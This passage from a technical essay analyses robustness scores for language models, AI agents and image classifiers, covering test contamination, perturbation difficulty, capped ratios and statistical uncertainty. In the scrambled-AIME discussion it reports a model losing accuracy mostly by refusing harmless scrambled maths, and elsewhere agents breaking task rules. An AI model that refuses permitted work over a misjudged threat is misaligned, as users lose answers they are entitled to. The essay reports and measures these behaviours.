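Memorized answers can also lower a robustness score by inflating clean accuracy. Language models train on text from the web, which includes published test questions and their answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar questions of some kind but scores 80% on one test because it has memorized some of the answers. If it gets 57% of the reworded versions right, R is 0.71. R would be 0.95 if clean accuracy were measured on unfamiliar questions of equal difficulty. Of the 23-point drop, 3 points come from the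 rewording and 20 from memorization.

Experiments that plant test questions in the training data support this explanation. *Hubble* (2025) reports that models trained on planted questions about what a pronoun refers to improved on those questions but not on partner questions that differed by only a few words. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that models that answer questions about images lost up to about 46% in accuracy on altered questions if they had trained on the test, while models without that training stayed comparatively stable.

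In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model averaged 42.5% over six benchmarks after training on clean data, and 53.3% when the training data included three copies of the benchmarks. If altering the questions removed that whole gain and did nothing else, R would be 0.80. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) finds that even one copy of a test raises scores, though only in models far smaller than commercial ones.

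Other results are hard to explain by memorised answers. In *GSM-Plus*, replacing the numbers in a question with others of the same length hardly affected accuracy, although models that relied on remembered answers should do badly after such a change. Most of the loss in accuracy came from extra steps, reversed questions, irrelevant facts and missing facts. A model could still have memorised the method of solution, which would still work with different numbers.

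The pattern in *Brittlebench* also points to fragility rather than recall of the questions' exact wording. If models were relying on such recall, a full paraphrase should harm them at least as much as a few typos, but for most models it did much less harm. Memory can survive rewording, though, which weakens this argument. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which training on masked or distorted copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean data of the same kind. Memory can therefore raise A_φ along with A_clean, so a high R doesn't show that a model never saw the test.

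For real models, the link between memorisation and scores seems moderate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.32, found by Zhang, Da and colleagues in 2024, between signs of memorisation and performance on variants of GSM8K. It adds that methods for detecting test questions in training data often disagree, so a tester can't simply remove the affected questions.

It is better to combine a paraphrase, which should leave the answer unchanged, with an edit to the numbers, which should change it, as *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does. A model that still gives the old answer after the numbers change has probably memorized it. New questions of the same difficulty, written after the model's training ended, would measure its accuracy on unaltered questions without the influence of memorized answers.

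### Whether the altered question is equally hard

If an alteration makes a question harder, R measures the added difficulty as well as the model's fragility, even when the right answer stays the same.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, in 13 ways, such as reversing words or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. They told the models how to undo most of the changes and say that the difficulty stays constant. But the model must now recover the problem as well as solve it. If it recovers the problem with probability d and then solves it as often as before, its accuracy is d × A_clean and R is d, so the ratio measures skill at unscrambling. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows and 65% when it ran up and down the columns,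 although the mathematics was the same.

Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus across the 13 changes. Most of Claude's losses were refusals. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. A refusal is a failure for a user who needs the answer, but it is not evidence of poor reasoning.

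A similar objection applies to *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2025), which replaced numbers with Greek letters and defined the letters at the end of the question, adding a step. GPT-4o fell from 97.5% to 82.5% and o1-mini from 97.5% to 92.5%. The test had 40 questions, so the models lost six and two correct answers respectively, though the paper's introduction gives GPT-4o's loss as 5%. Both models started high partly because the researchers compiled the questions with the help of answers on which four models, including these two, agreed. The paper's "drop rate" subtracts one accuracy from the other, which gives 15% for GPT-4o, while the performance drop rate gives 15.4%.

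*GSM-Plus* includes both rewordings and alterations that change the problem. In one original question, Janet eats some of her ducks' eggs, bakes with others and sells the rest. Rewording the question leaves the arithmetic unchanged, but a variation in which she also uses two eggs for a hair mask requires another subtraction. Another variation omits the number of eggs, so the right response is to point out that it is missing. An average over all eight variations is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles rewording.

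Results on questions with missing facts also vary widely between tests. In *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a Bengali version of GSM-Plus, newer open models handled between 6.6% and 31.8% of these questions correctly. The four models Golsefid tested flagged missing information 92% to 95% of the time. The two tests differ in language and models, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

Researchers check their alterations in several ways. Golsefid used automatic checks that rejected 21% of the candidate questions. Romanou and colleagues found that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked kept all the necessary information, so these could still be answered, though their difficulty may have changed. In the *PromptRobust* study, at least 85% of human judges accepted the altered instructions. But Nalbandyan and colleagues object that such attacks can "considerably change the semantics" of the input.

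Li and colleagues tested difficulty more directly by comparing people's accuracy on the original and altered questions. People got 96.8% of the originals and 98.8% of the variations right, so the variations were apparently no harder for them. However, if both figures covered the same questions, people would have got both questions right in at least 95.5% of the pairs. The paper reports 92.1%, so the human results can't all describe the same set of questions. An extra step that makes a weaker solver fail would also have little effect on people who score this high.

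Some alterations preserve the task but remove useful clues. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that translates programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Java. Changing a line's indentation is often harmless in COBOL but can change what a Python program does, so judging whether the alteration is fair requires knowing the language. The researchers also replaced descriptive variable names with gibberish. The program still runs the same way, but a human programmer would also find it harder to translate. Ackerman and colleagues expected the system to do worse with gibberish than with slightly altered names.

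## AI agents under faults, rewording and misleading information

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a booking database. Rewording an instruction can mislead an agent, as it can any language model, but an agent also depends on what its tools return and on the notes and documents it works from. Testers usually replace accuracy in the robustness score with the agent's success rate, the share of tasks it completes correctly.

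Researchers have begun to test agents under several kinds of difficulty at once. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), for example, combines repeated runs, reworded tasks and tool failures. Two larger studies from 2026 divide perturbed performance by clean performance, and most of the statistical problems that this ratio can cause occur in at least one of them.

### Three capped ratios

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They split reliability into four dimensions: consistency over repeated runs, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety.

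The tasks come from two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and the study covers the 165 in its validation set. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24.

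The protocol calls for five runs of every unaltered task, and for three perturbations:

- **Faults.** Each tool call has a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- **Environment.** The data keep their content but change format. In τ-bench, "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM.
- **Prompt.** GPT-4o writes five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

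For each perturbation, the score is

R = min(A_φ / A_clean, 1)

and the robustness of the agent is the plain average of the three scores. The cap keeps every score between 0 and 1, like the study's other metrics.

### Scores near the ceiling

Rabanser and colleagues report "ceiling effects" for faults and environment changes, meaning that most models score too close to 1 to be told apart. The numbers are on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The table summarises its 15 agents:

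| Perturbation | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest | Agents at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Environment | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Prompt | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1 |

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results from GAIA and τ-bench, shows a similar pattern. Eight agents score 1.00 for robustness to faults, while scores for robustness to prompt changes range from 0.76 to 0.96.

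Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle real technical failures well but do worse when instructions are reworded. The strength of the perturbations may explain much of this difference. In their pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, and passes the error to the agent only if all three attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. Since 20% of calls are faulty, the agent sees an error on only 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of seeing any error, and it can still try again after one. The rewording, by contrast, affects every task. If the pseudocode matches the software, a fault score of 1.00 is weak evidence that an agent recovers well from faults.

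One agent scored only 0.62 on faults in GAIA. The figures for the two benchmarks and their published averages show that it was GPT-5.2, which Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page lists at 1.00 on faults in τ-bench. It is surprising that so few errors would cause such a large loss, and something else may have gone wrong in the GAIA test.

Rabanser and colleagues caution that their perturbations cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice. For instance, they did not test how agents handle a new version of a tool or a reorganised database.

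The prompt scores vary more and depend on the benchmark. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, has the lowest prompt score on GAIA (0.66) but a perfect one on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread instruction does less damage in τ-bench because the agent can take only a few valid actions, whereas in GAIA it may start an entirely different web search. Chance may also play a part. Claude 3 Haiku solves only about 21 of the 165 GAIA questions (12.9%), so losing seven of those would be enough to lower its prompt score to 0.67.

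The prompt score doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone, since the new versions also contain typos, which did more harm than clean paraphrases in *Brittlebench*. The new versions also sometimes change the difficulty. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent can skip the first step.

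Averaging the scores for prompts, faults and environment changes hides much of the difference in prompt scores. On GAIA, one agent scores 0.96 on prompts and another 0.69, but their robustness averages are 0.99 and 0.87 because both do well on faults and environment changes.

An advantage of dividing by clean accuracy is that faulty tasks affect R less. If a quarter of the tasks have wrong answer keys and every agent fails them, clean and perturbed accuracy both fall by a quarter, and R stays the same. As one would expect, when Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, accuracy rose substantially but robustness did not reliably improve.

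Leaked answers push R towards 1, because an agent that copies an answer from a file gets it right however the question is worded. The Princeton team found three ways agents could reach GAIA's correct answers, including through a file in a folder the agent could open. The team closed off all three before producing the final results.

### The cost of capping at 1

A perturbation that has no effect should leave the success rate unchanged on average, but any single measurement of the ratio will come out a little above or below 1 by chance. Capping the ratio at 1 lowers the results above 1 and leaves those below it unchanged, which biases the average downward.

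Suppose the measured ratio has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Half the time it is above 1, and the cap turns it into exactly 1. The other half of the time it is below 1, with an average of 1 − 0.8σ. The expected capped score is therefore

E[min(R, 1)] = 1 − σ / √(2π) ≈ 1 − 0.4σ

With σ = 0.1 this is 0.96, so an agent that loses nothing would seem to lose 4% of its successes. A σ of 0.1 is realistic, since comparing single runs on two unrelated sets of 165 tasks at a 50% success rate would give about that value. Using the same tasks on both sides of the comparison and running them several times makes σ smaller.

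Averaging the three perturbations doesn't remove the bias, because each capped score is too low on average. The bias is also uneven:

| True ratio | Expected capped score, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.960 |
| 0.95 | 0.930 |
| 0.90 | 0.892 |
| 0.80 | 0.799 |

An agent that loses a tenth of its successes has a true score 0.10 below that of an unaffected agent, but their expected capped scores differ by only about 0.07. Unaffected agents with different success rates also get different scores, because the ratio is noisier for agents that rarely succeed. For an unaffected agent with a success rate of 13% on the same two sets of 165 tasks, σ would be almost 0.3 and the expected capped score only about 0.9.

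The GAIA scores for environment changes are close to what a harmless perturbation would produce with scores capped at 1.00. If the changes had no effect, about half the agents would score exactly 1.00, and 8 of the 15 do. The observed mean of 0.98 matches the formula's result for σ = 0.05 and no real effect. The capped scores contain little evidence that the format changes hurt the agents, though the changes could still have done some harm.

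A reasonable argument for capping the ratios at 1 is that the cap stops an accidental gain under one perturbation from hiding a real loss under another. If an agent's ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, the uncapped average is 1.0 and the capped average is 0.9. Publishing the uncapped ratios as well would let readers see whether a score at the ceiling was really 1.00 or 1.15.

### Why safety is not in the average

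The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, which are what matter for safety. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

The paper calculates its safety score by multiplying the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity of the breaches, weighted from 0.25 to 1, and subtracting the result from one. The agent in the example would score 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower the total by only 0.0025. Even a separate safety score would obscure them, since an agent that commits only minor breaches, in 4% of tasks, would also score 0.99. The paper recommends treating safety as a hard constraint, so that other strengths can't offset any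 decline in it.

An agent can be highly robust and still unsafe. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a robustness of 0.98 for the model on τ-bench. The model succeeded in only 20.5% of its attempts, and a language model judged that it broke at least one rule in 64% of them. The robustness score counts successes and does not measure what an agent does when it fails.

Claude 3 Haiku's robustness is slightly above that of GPT-5.5, which scores 0.97 with a success rate of 79.5%, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for that model. It is well above GPT-5.2's 0.92. The percentages and ratios published for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2 fit whole numbers of successes in 78 attempts, which would be three per task instead of the five in the protocol:

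| Model | Clean successes | Altered environment | Reworded prompt | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16 | 15 | 16 or more | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 42 | 41 | 0.92 |

If these counts are right, Claude 3 Haiku's environment score of 0.938 means that it lost one of its 16 successes. GPT-5.2 lost more, but even in its worst condition it succeeded more than twice as often as Claude 3 Haiku.

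### Missing, irrelevant and false information

The perturbations in the Princeton study leave the agent with all the information it needs. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when some of that information is missing or wrong. It alters four things an agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the descriptions of the tools. For each, it removes information, adds irrelevant information, or replaces correct information with something false, which gives 12 families of perturbation.

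Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in banking, consulting and law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks in ordinary software and is graded pass or fail. Each model attempted every task once unchanged and once with each of 12 families of perturbations, or 25 clean and 300 perturbed attempts per model on each benchmark.

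The altered task must keep its goal and its correct answer, and a separate language model checked that it could still be solved. When information is missing, the agent may have to ask a simulated user, who then supplies it. In one banking task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The correct method was to subtract the purchase multiple from the buyer's own multiple and multiply by the target's earnings: (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the notes, though it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent did not reread the slides or ask for the number, and reported the purchase price instead, 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0 million dollars.

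Every model lost performance on both benchmarks. The loss columns show the relative loss:

| Model | APEX clean | APEX perturbed | Loss (%) | Toolathlon clean | Toolathlon perturbed | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4 | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
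| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5 | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also helped construct the test by choosing which part of a task to alter and how. That might have favoured it. Its loss is one of the smallest on APEX-Agents, but is in the middle on Toolathlon.

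For the five models with detailed results, removing information from the user's request was by far the most damaging change on Toolathlon. On APEX-Agents, the damage was spread more evenly across the kinds of change, though changes to procedures and added irrelevant material did somewhat more damage than the others.

Xu and colleagues also read the records of 30 perturbed attempts, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task it had solved in clean form. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. They examined only failures, so their sample doesn't show how often an agent noticed a problem and recovered.

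Agents can also use more text to succeed under perturbation. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more text on average in its successful perturbed attempts than in its successful clean ones, mainly because a few attempts became very long. A robustness score does not reflect this increase, because a success after many mistakes counts the same as a quick one.

### A better ratio and a worse result

On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 has the smallest relative loss of the ten models, 2.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the largest, 46.6%. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores higher on the perturbed tasks, 47.0 to Kimi-K3's 39.0, so it is the better choice of the two when misleading information is always present. GPT-5.6-Sol is much better than either, at 80.6.

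Since A_φ = A_clean × R, the model with the lower R scores higher under perturbation whenever its clean score is higher by a larger factor than its R is lower. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's clean score is 2.2 times Kimi-K3's (88.0 / 40.0), while Kimi-K3's R is only 1.8 times as high (0.975 / 0.534), so DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores higher under perturbation. On APEX-Agents, 13 of the 45 pairs of models rank differently by R than by perturbed score, and seven of those 13 include Kimi-K3.

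Xu and colleagues divide the loss in points by the clean score so that weak models don't look robust "simply because they have less to lose". For example, on Toolathlon, Qwen3.8-Max has the third-smallest loss in points, 4.9, but that is 40.8% of its clean score of 12. Kimi-K3 loses the most points, 9.0, but is in the middle of the group by relative loss.

Kimi-K3 has the lowest clean score on APEX-Agents, yet it loses the least, both in points and as a share of that score. Dividing by the clean score corrects for how much a model could lose, but it doesn't give an advantage to models with higher clean scores.

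The other reason for dividing is that the two benchmarks use different scales, so Xu and colleagues compare them only by relative loss. Relative loss puts both on the same scale, but it still depends on how each benchmark gives credit. If a perturbation spoils half of every piece of work that was previously perfect, the relative loss is 50% with partial credit and 100% with pass-or-fail marking.

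### Two averages of the same ten losses

Xu and colleagues report an average relative loss of 26.4% on Toolathlon, which they calculated from the average clean score (25.0) and the average perturbed score (18.4). Averaging the ten relative losses in the table instead gives 29.9%.

The order of averaging and dividing made no difference to a single detector's rPC, but it matters here because the ten models have different denominators. Dividing the averages gives each model a weight proportional to its clean score:

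mean A_φ / mean A_clean = Σ A_clean,i · R_i / Σ A_clean,i

GPT-5.6-Sol, with a clean score of 34, therefore counts almost three times as much as Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 12. On Toolathlon, the weakest models lost the largest shares, so giving them less weight makes the average loss smaller. On APEX-Agents, the size of the loss depended little on the clean score, and the two methods give almost the same result, 21.8% and 21.6%.

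The comparison between the benchmarks depends on how the loss is calculated. Toolathlon's average relative loss is 4.6 percentage points larger than that of APEX-Agents when calculated from the models' average scores, and 8.3 points larger when calculated for each model and then averaged. In raw points, the models lost more on APEX-Agents (15.3 on average) than on Toolathlon (6.6).

The ratio of the averages is the share of the ten models' combined successes that disappeared. Averaging the ratios instead gives the loss of a typical model, which is closer to what most readers would expect "average loss" to mean. This average is less stable, because a model with very few clean successes can have an extreme ratio and still counts as much as any other. If one model had solved no clean tasks, both its ratio and the average of the ratios would be undefined.

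### How much of a score is luck

Hunyuan-3-High solved four of 25 clean Toolathlon tasks, a score of 16%. Its success rate under perturbation was 8.3%, a relative loss of 48.1%. If it had solved one more clean task, the loss would have been 58.5%, and with one fewer it would have been 30.8%.

The usual way to estimate the uncertainty of a ratio is to work with its natural logarithm, because errors in a ratio multiply instead of adding. If the clean and perturbed results come from unrelated attempts, n clean and m perturbed, then approximately

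Var(ln R) = (1 − A_clean) / (n · A_clean) + (1 − A_φ) / (m · A_φ)

For Hunyuan-3-High, the clean attempts contribute 0.84 / 4 = 0.21 to the variance of ln R, and the perturbed attempts contribute 0.917 / 25 = 0.037. The total variance is 0.247, which gives a standard deviation of 0.50. A 95% interval covers about two standard deviations either side of ln R, so its limits are R divided and multiplied by roughly 2.7. For the model's robustness score of 0.52, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.4. About 85% of the variance comes from the 25 clean attempts, so running more perturbed attempts would hardly narrow the interval.

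The calculation is rough because the approximation is poor for such small counts and the 300 perturbed attempts are 12 versions of the same 25 tasks. They provide less information than 300 independent attempts would, which widens the interval.

Pairing usually narrows it. Each perturbed task has a clean counterpart, and a task that is too hard for the model will fail on both sides, so part of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. With a tasks solved both times, b lost and c gained, the formula for paired results is

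Var(ln R) = (b + c) / ((a + b)(a + c))

Suppose a model solves four of 25 clean tasks and two of the perturbed versions from one family, so that R is 0.5:

| Overlap between the solved tasks | a | b | c | Variance of ln R | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both perturbed successes are tasks solved before | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| No relation between the two results | | | | 0.67 | 0.82 |
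| Both perturbed successes are new | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Pairing helps a lot if the model keeps solving the same tasks, but doesn't help if it solves different ones. Even in the best case, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. The published success rates aren't enough to determine which case applies, because that requires knowing how many tasks the model stopped solving and how many it started solving.

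The study reports its main results without error bars, which some of the comparisons need. Xu and colleagues call GLM-5.2 the least robust model on Toolathlon, with a loss of 55.6%. Hunyuan-3-High lost 48.1%. Both models solved four clean tasks, and they differ by only about four successes in 300 perturbed attempts. GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0% isn't possible for 25 pass-or-fail tasks attempted once, because each task is worth 4%. Perhaps the model was run more than once.

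The same caution applies to the edits of tool descriptions, because each group had only 19 to 23 tasks. For Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. Xu and colleagues offer a sensible explanation, that a false description produces no error message to warn the agent. But the larger drop is a net loss of only four tasks, compared with one in each of the other groups.

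DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop on APEX-Agents is too large to be due to chance. Even if the 12 versions of each task carried no more information than one, and treating partial credit as pass or fail, its ratio of 0.53 would have an interval of about 0.34 to 0.83. By the same calculation, the interval for Kimi-K3's near-perfect 0.975 would be 0.5 to 1.9. Kimi-K3's clean score of 40.0 is also oddly low, given that its predecessor, Kimi-K2.6, scored 68.0. If its single clean run scored low by chance, the ratio's denominator is too small and the model looks more robust than it is. Kimi-K3 has the lowest clean score of the ten models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest. Errors that made those scores too extreme would make Kimi-K3's loss look too small and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's too large.

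The overall finding that such perturbations do harm is much better supported, because all 20 comparisons show a loss. The absolute level on Toolathlon is less certain, because it is based on only the 25 of 79 tasks for which the clean run and all 12 perturbed versions finished within the computing budget. These tasks may not be typical of the rest.

The number of tasks needed for a precise score depends heavily on how often the model succeeds. Suppose the true R is 0.9 and a tester wants a standard deviation of 0.05. If pairing the clean and perturbed runs doesn't reduce the variance, this takes about 210 tasks in each condition when the clean success rate is 80%, and about 3,600 when it is 16%. Repeating the same 25 tasks averages out random variation between attempts, but the score still depends on which tasks were chosen. For a model that solves only four of the 25, choosing easier tasks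 would help more than adding perturbations.

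## How scores for several perturbations are combined

A robustness score covers one perturbation, but someone choosing a network usually wants one figure for a whole set. Combining the scores requires deciding which failures matter and whether a gain on one perturbation can make up for a loss on another. This decision matters in the 2019 table of ten common corruptions, where two networks have the same total for quite different reasons.

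### Sums, means and minimums

Laugros and colleagues defined the combined score as a sum, so it grows with the number of perturbations. A network that averages 0.85 over ten perturbations scores 8.5, while one that averages 0.60 over fifteen scores 9.0. Sums can therefore be compared only when they cover the same perturbations. Dividing the sum by the number of perturbations gives the mean, which for object detectors is the same as rPC.

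The mean still depends on which perturbations are in the set, and adding harmless ones shrinks the differences between networks. The fully augmented network averaged 0.97 over the ten corruptions and the standard one 0.85, a gap of 0.12. Adding ten perturbations that harm neither network would halve the gap to 0.06. The networks would keep their order, but a pass mark would become easier to reach. If a buyer required a mean of 0.90, the standard network would pass after its developer added six perturbations on which it scored 1. The 2025 ISO draft avoids this problem by applying a threshold to each perturbation separately.

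Gains on some perturbations also offset losses on others. The table gives several combined scores for the five networks, calculated from the published scores. "LL" again marks the least-likely versions of the attacks used in training.

| Network | Sum of ten scores | Geometric mean | Lowest score | Sum with noise counted three times and blur four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.49 | 0.846 | 0.72 | 12.45 |
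| FGSM | 8.49 | 0.846 | 0.69 | 13.04 |
| FGSM-LL | 8.50 | 0.845 | 0.67 | 13.15 |
| PGD | 8.53 | 0.849 | 0.69 | 13.25 |
| PGD-LL | 8.43 | 0.836 | 0.61 | 13.10 |

The standard network and the FGSM-trained network have the same total score, 8.49. The FGSM-trained network scores a combined 0.31 higher on noise (0.91 vs. 0.81), blur (0.91 vs. 0.78) and interference, and a combined 0.31 lower on six other corruptions, mainly contrast (0.78 vs. 0.87), translation (0.82 vs. 0.89) and brightness.

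The geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, which penalises uneven results. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. The penalty doesn't separate these two networks, because their scores are about equally uneven. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero. The standard network scored 0.00 on the white-box PGD attack, so including that attack would make its geometric mean zero regardless of its other scores.

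The geometric mean does have one real advantage for benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, which divide by a reference network's errors. If E_c is a network's error rate on corruption c and B_c is the reference network's, then

(∏ E_c / B_c)^(1/n) = (∏ E_c)^(1/n) / (∏ B_c)^(1/n)

The reference network provides the same divisor for every network's score, so the choice of reference can't change the ranking, although it can with the mean corruption error.

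If the networks are compared by their lowest scores, the standard network is ahead, 0.72 to 0.69. Both scores are for colour changes, and the comparison ignores the other nine corruptions. Random measurement error also tends to make the lowest score too low. If a network's true score were the same on all ten corruptions and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest of the ten measured scores would be about 0.05 too low on average.

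### Recounting the 2019 table

Suppose the 2019 set had three noises and four blurs, like ImageNet-C, instead of one of each, and each network scored the same on every noise and the same on every blur. The standard network's total would rise by 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.78 to 12.45, and the FGSM-trained network's by 2 × 0.91 + 3 × 0.91 to 13.04. The two networks would no longer tie, and all four adversarially trained networks would score higher than the standard one.

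The assumption that the added corruptions score alike is nearly right for the standard network. Its published scores on the five extra noises and blurs total 3.94, compared with the assumed 3.96. Laugros and colleagues give no such scores for the FGSM-trained network, but it would keep its lead unless it averaged below 0.79 on those five corruptions. That seems unlikely, because it scores 0.91 on both Gaussian noise and defocus blur, and corruptions within each family overlap strongly.

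Counting contrast, brightness and translation twice instead favours the standard network, which scores 11.19 against 10.96 for the FGSM-trained one. With the same networks, the 2019 study could therefore have reported that adversarial training helps or harms robustness to common corruptions, depending on which corruptions it included.

### Accuracy under every attack at once

Research on attacks mostly avoids averaging scores across perturbations. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public ranking of image classifiers, uses **robust accuracy**, the share of items that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in an allowed set, so a single error makes an item count as wrong. One of its CIFAR-10 rankings allows every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8/255 of the full range.

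Robust accuracy can't be calculated from the accuracies under separate attacks. Suppose two attacks each leave a classifier with 60% accuracy, so each spoils 40 of 100 items. If both spoil the same 40, the classifier is still right on 60 under either attack. If they spoil 40 different items each, only 20 are left. If the two attacks' successes are unrelated, the expected number is 36. In general, for k perturbations with accuracies A₁ to A_k,

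max(0, A₁ + … + A_k − (k − 1)) ≤ A_joint ≤ min(A₁, …, A_k)

where A_joint is the share of items right under all of them. The mean and the minimum are 60% in each of these cases, so neither reveals how many items an attacker with both methods could spoil.

The allowed set includes leaving the item unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy is the share of originally correct answers that stay correct under every perturbation. For a single perturbation, this is the survival rate used for language models. Answers that are correct only after a perturbation don't count, so they can't offset answers that become wrong.

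Trying every allowed change is impossible, so Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and the fourth is a black-box attack. Each attack runs only on the items that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, so the items left at the end are those it classifies correctly under all four.

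The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might spoil more items. The developers of one defence reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and repeating the black-box attack from 30 random starting points lowered it further, to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues had reason to suspect that 18.5% was too high, because the black-box attack had spoiled many items that the white-box attacks missed, even though white-box attacks have more information. AutoAttack now issues a warning when this happens. *RobustBench* also excludes some kinds of defence, such as classifiers that answer partly at random, because standard attacks can fail on them even when the classifier is no harder to fool.

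Averaging over attacks is misleading because an attacker can choose the most effective one. Croce and colleagues repeat this criticism, originally made by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, of an earlier benchmark called DEEPSEC. The white-box scores from the 2019 study show the difference:

| Trained on | FGSM | FGSM-LL | PGD | PGD-LL | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
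| FGSM-LL | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| PGD-LL | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The FGSM-trained network ranks second by mean score and last by lowest score. An attacker who uses PGD can reduce its accuracy to 27% of its clean accuracy, even though it does well against the three weaker attacks. Its score under all four attacks together could be even lower.

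Adding a weak attack raises the mean accuracy across attacks but can't raise robust accuracy, so a benchmark's organisers can safely include every attack they know. Adding an exact copy of an attack doesn't change robust accuracy. But robust accuracy tends to fall as the set of attacks grows, so two robust accuracies are comparable only if they were measured with the same allowed changes and similarly thorough attacks.

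For common corruptions, *RobustBench* reports the average accuracy over types and severities, because nobody is choosing the corruption to cause an error. Requiring a correct answer under every random corruption would be much stricter. If a classifier has a 98% chance of labelling an image correctly each time a tester adds fresh noise, and the results are independent, it has a 36% chance of being right 50 times in a row. The 98% figure is the relevant one for a camera owner who takes one picture at a time.

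### Expected frequency or the worst case

If a tester knows how often each perturbation occurs, the natural combination is a weighted mean:

R_w = Σ w_φ R_φ

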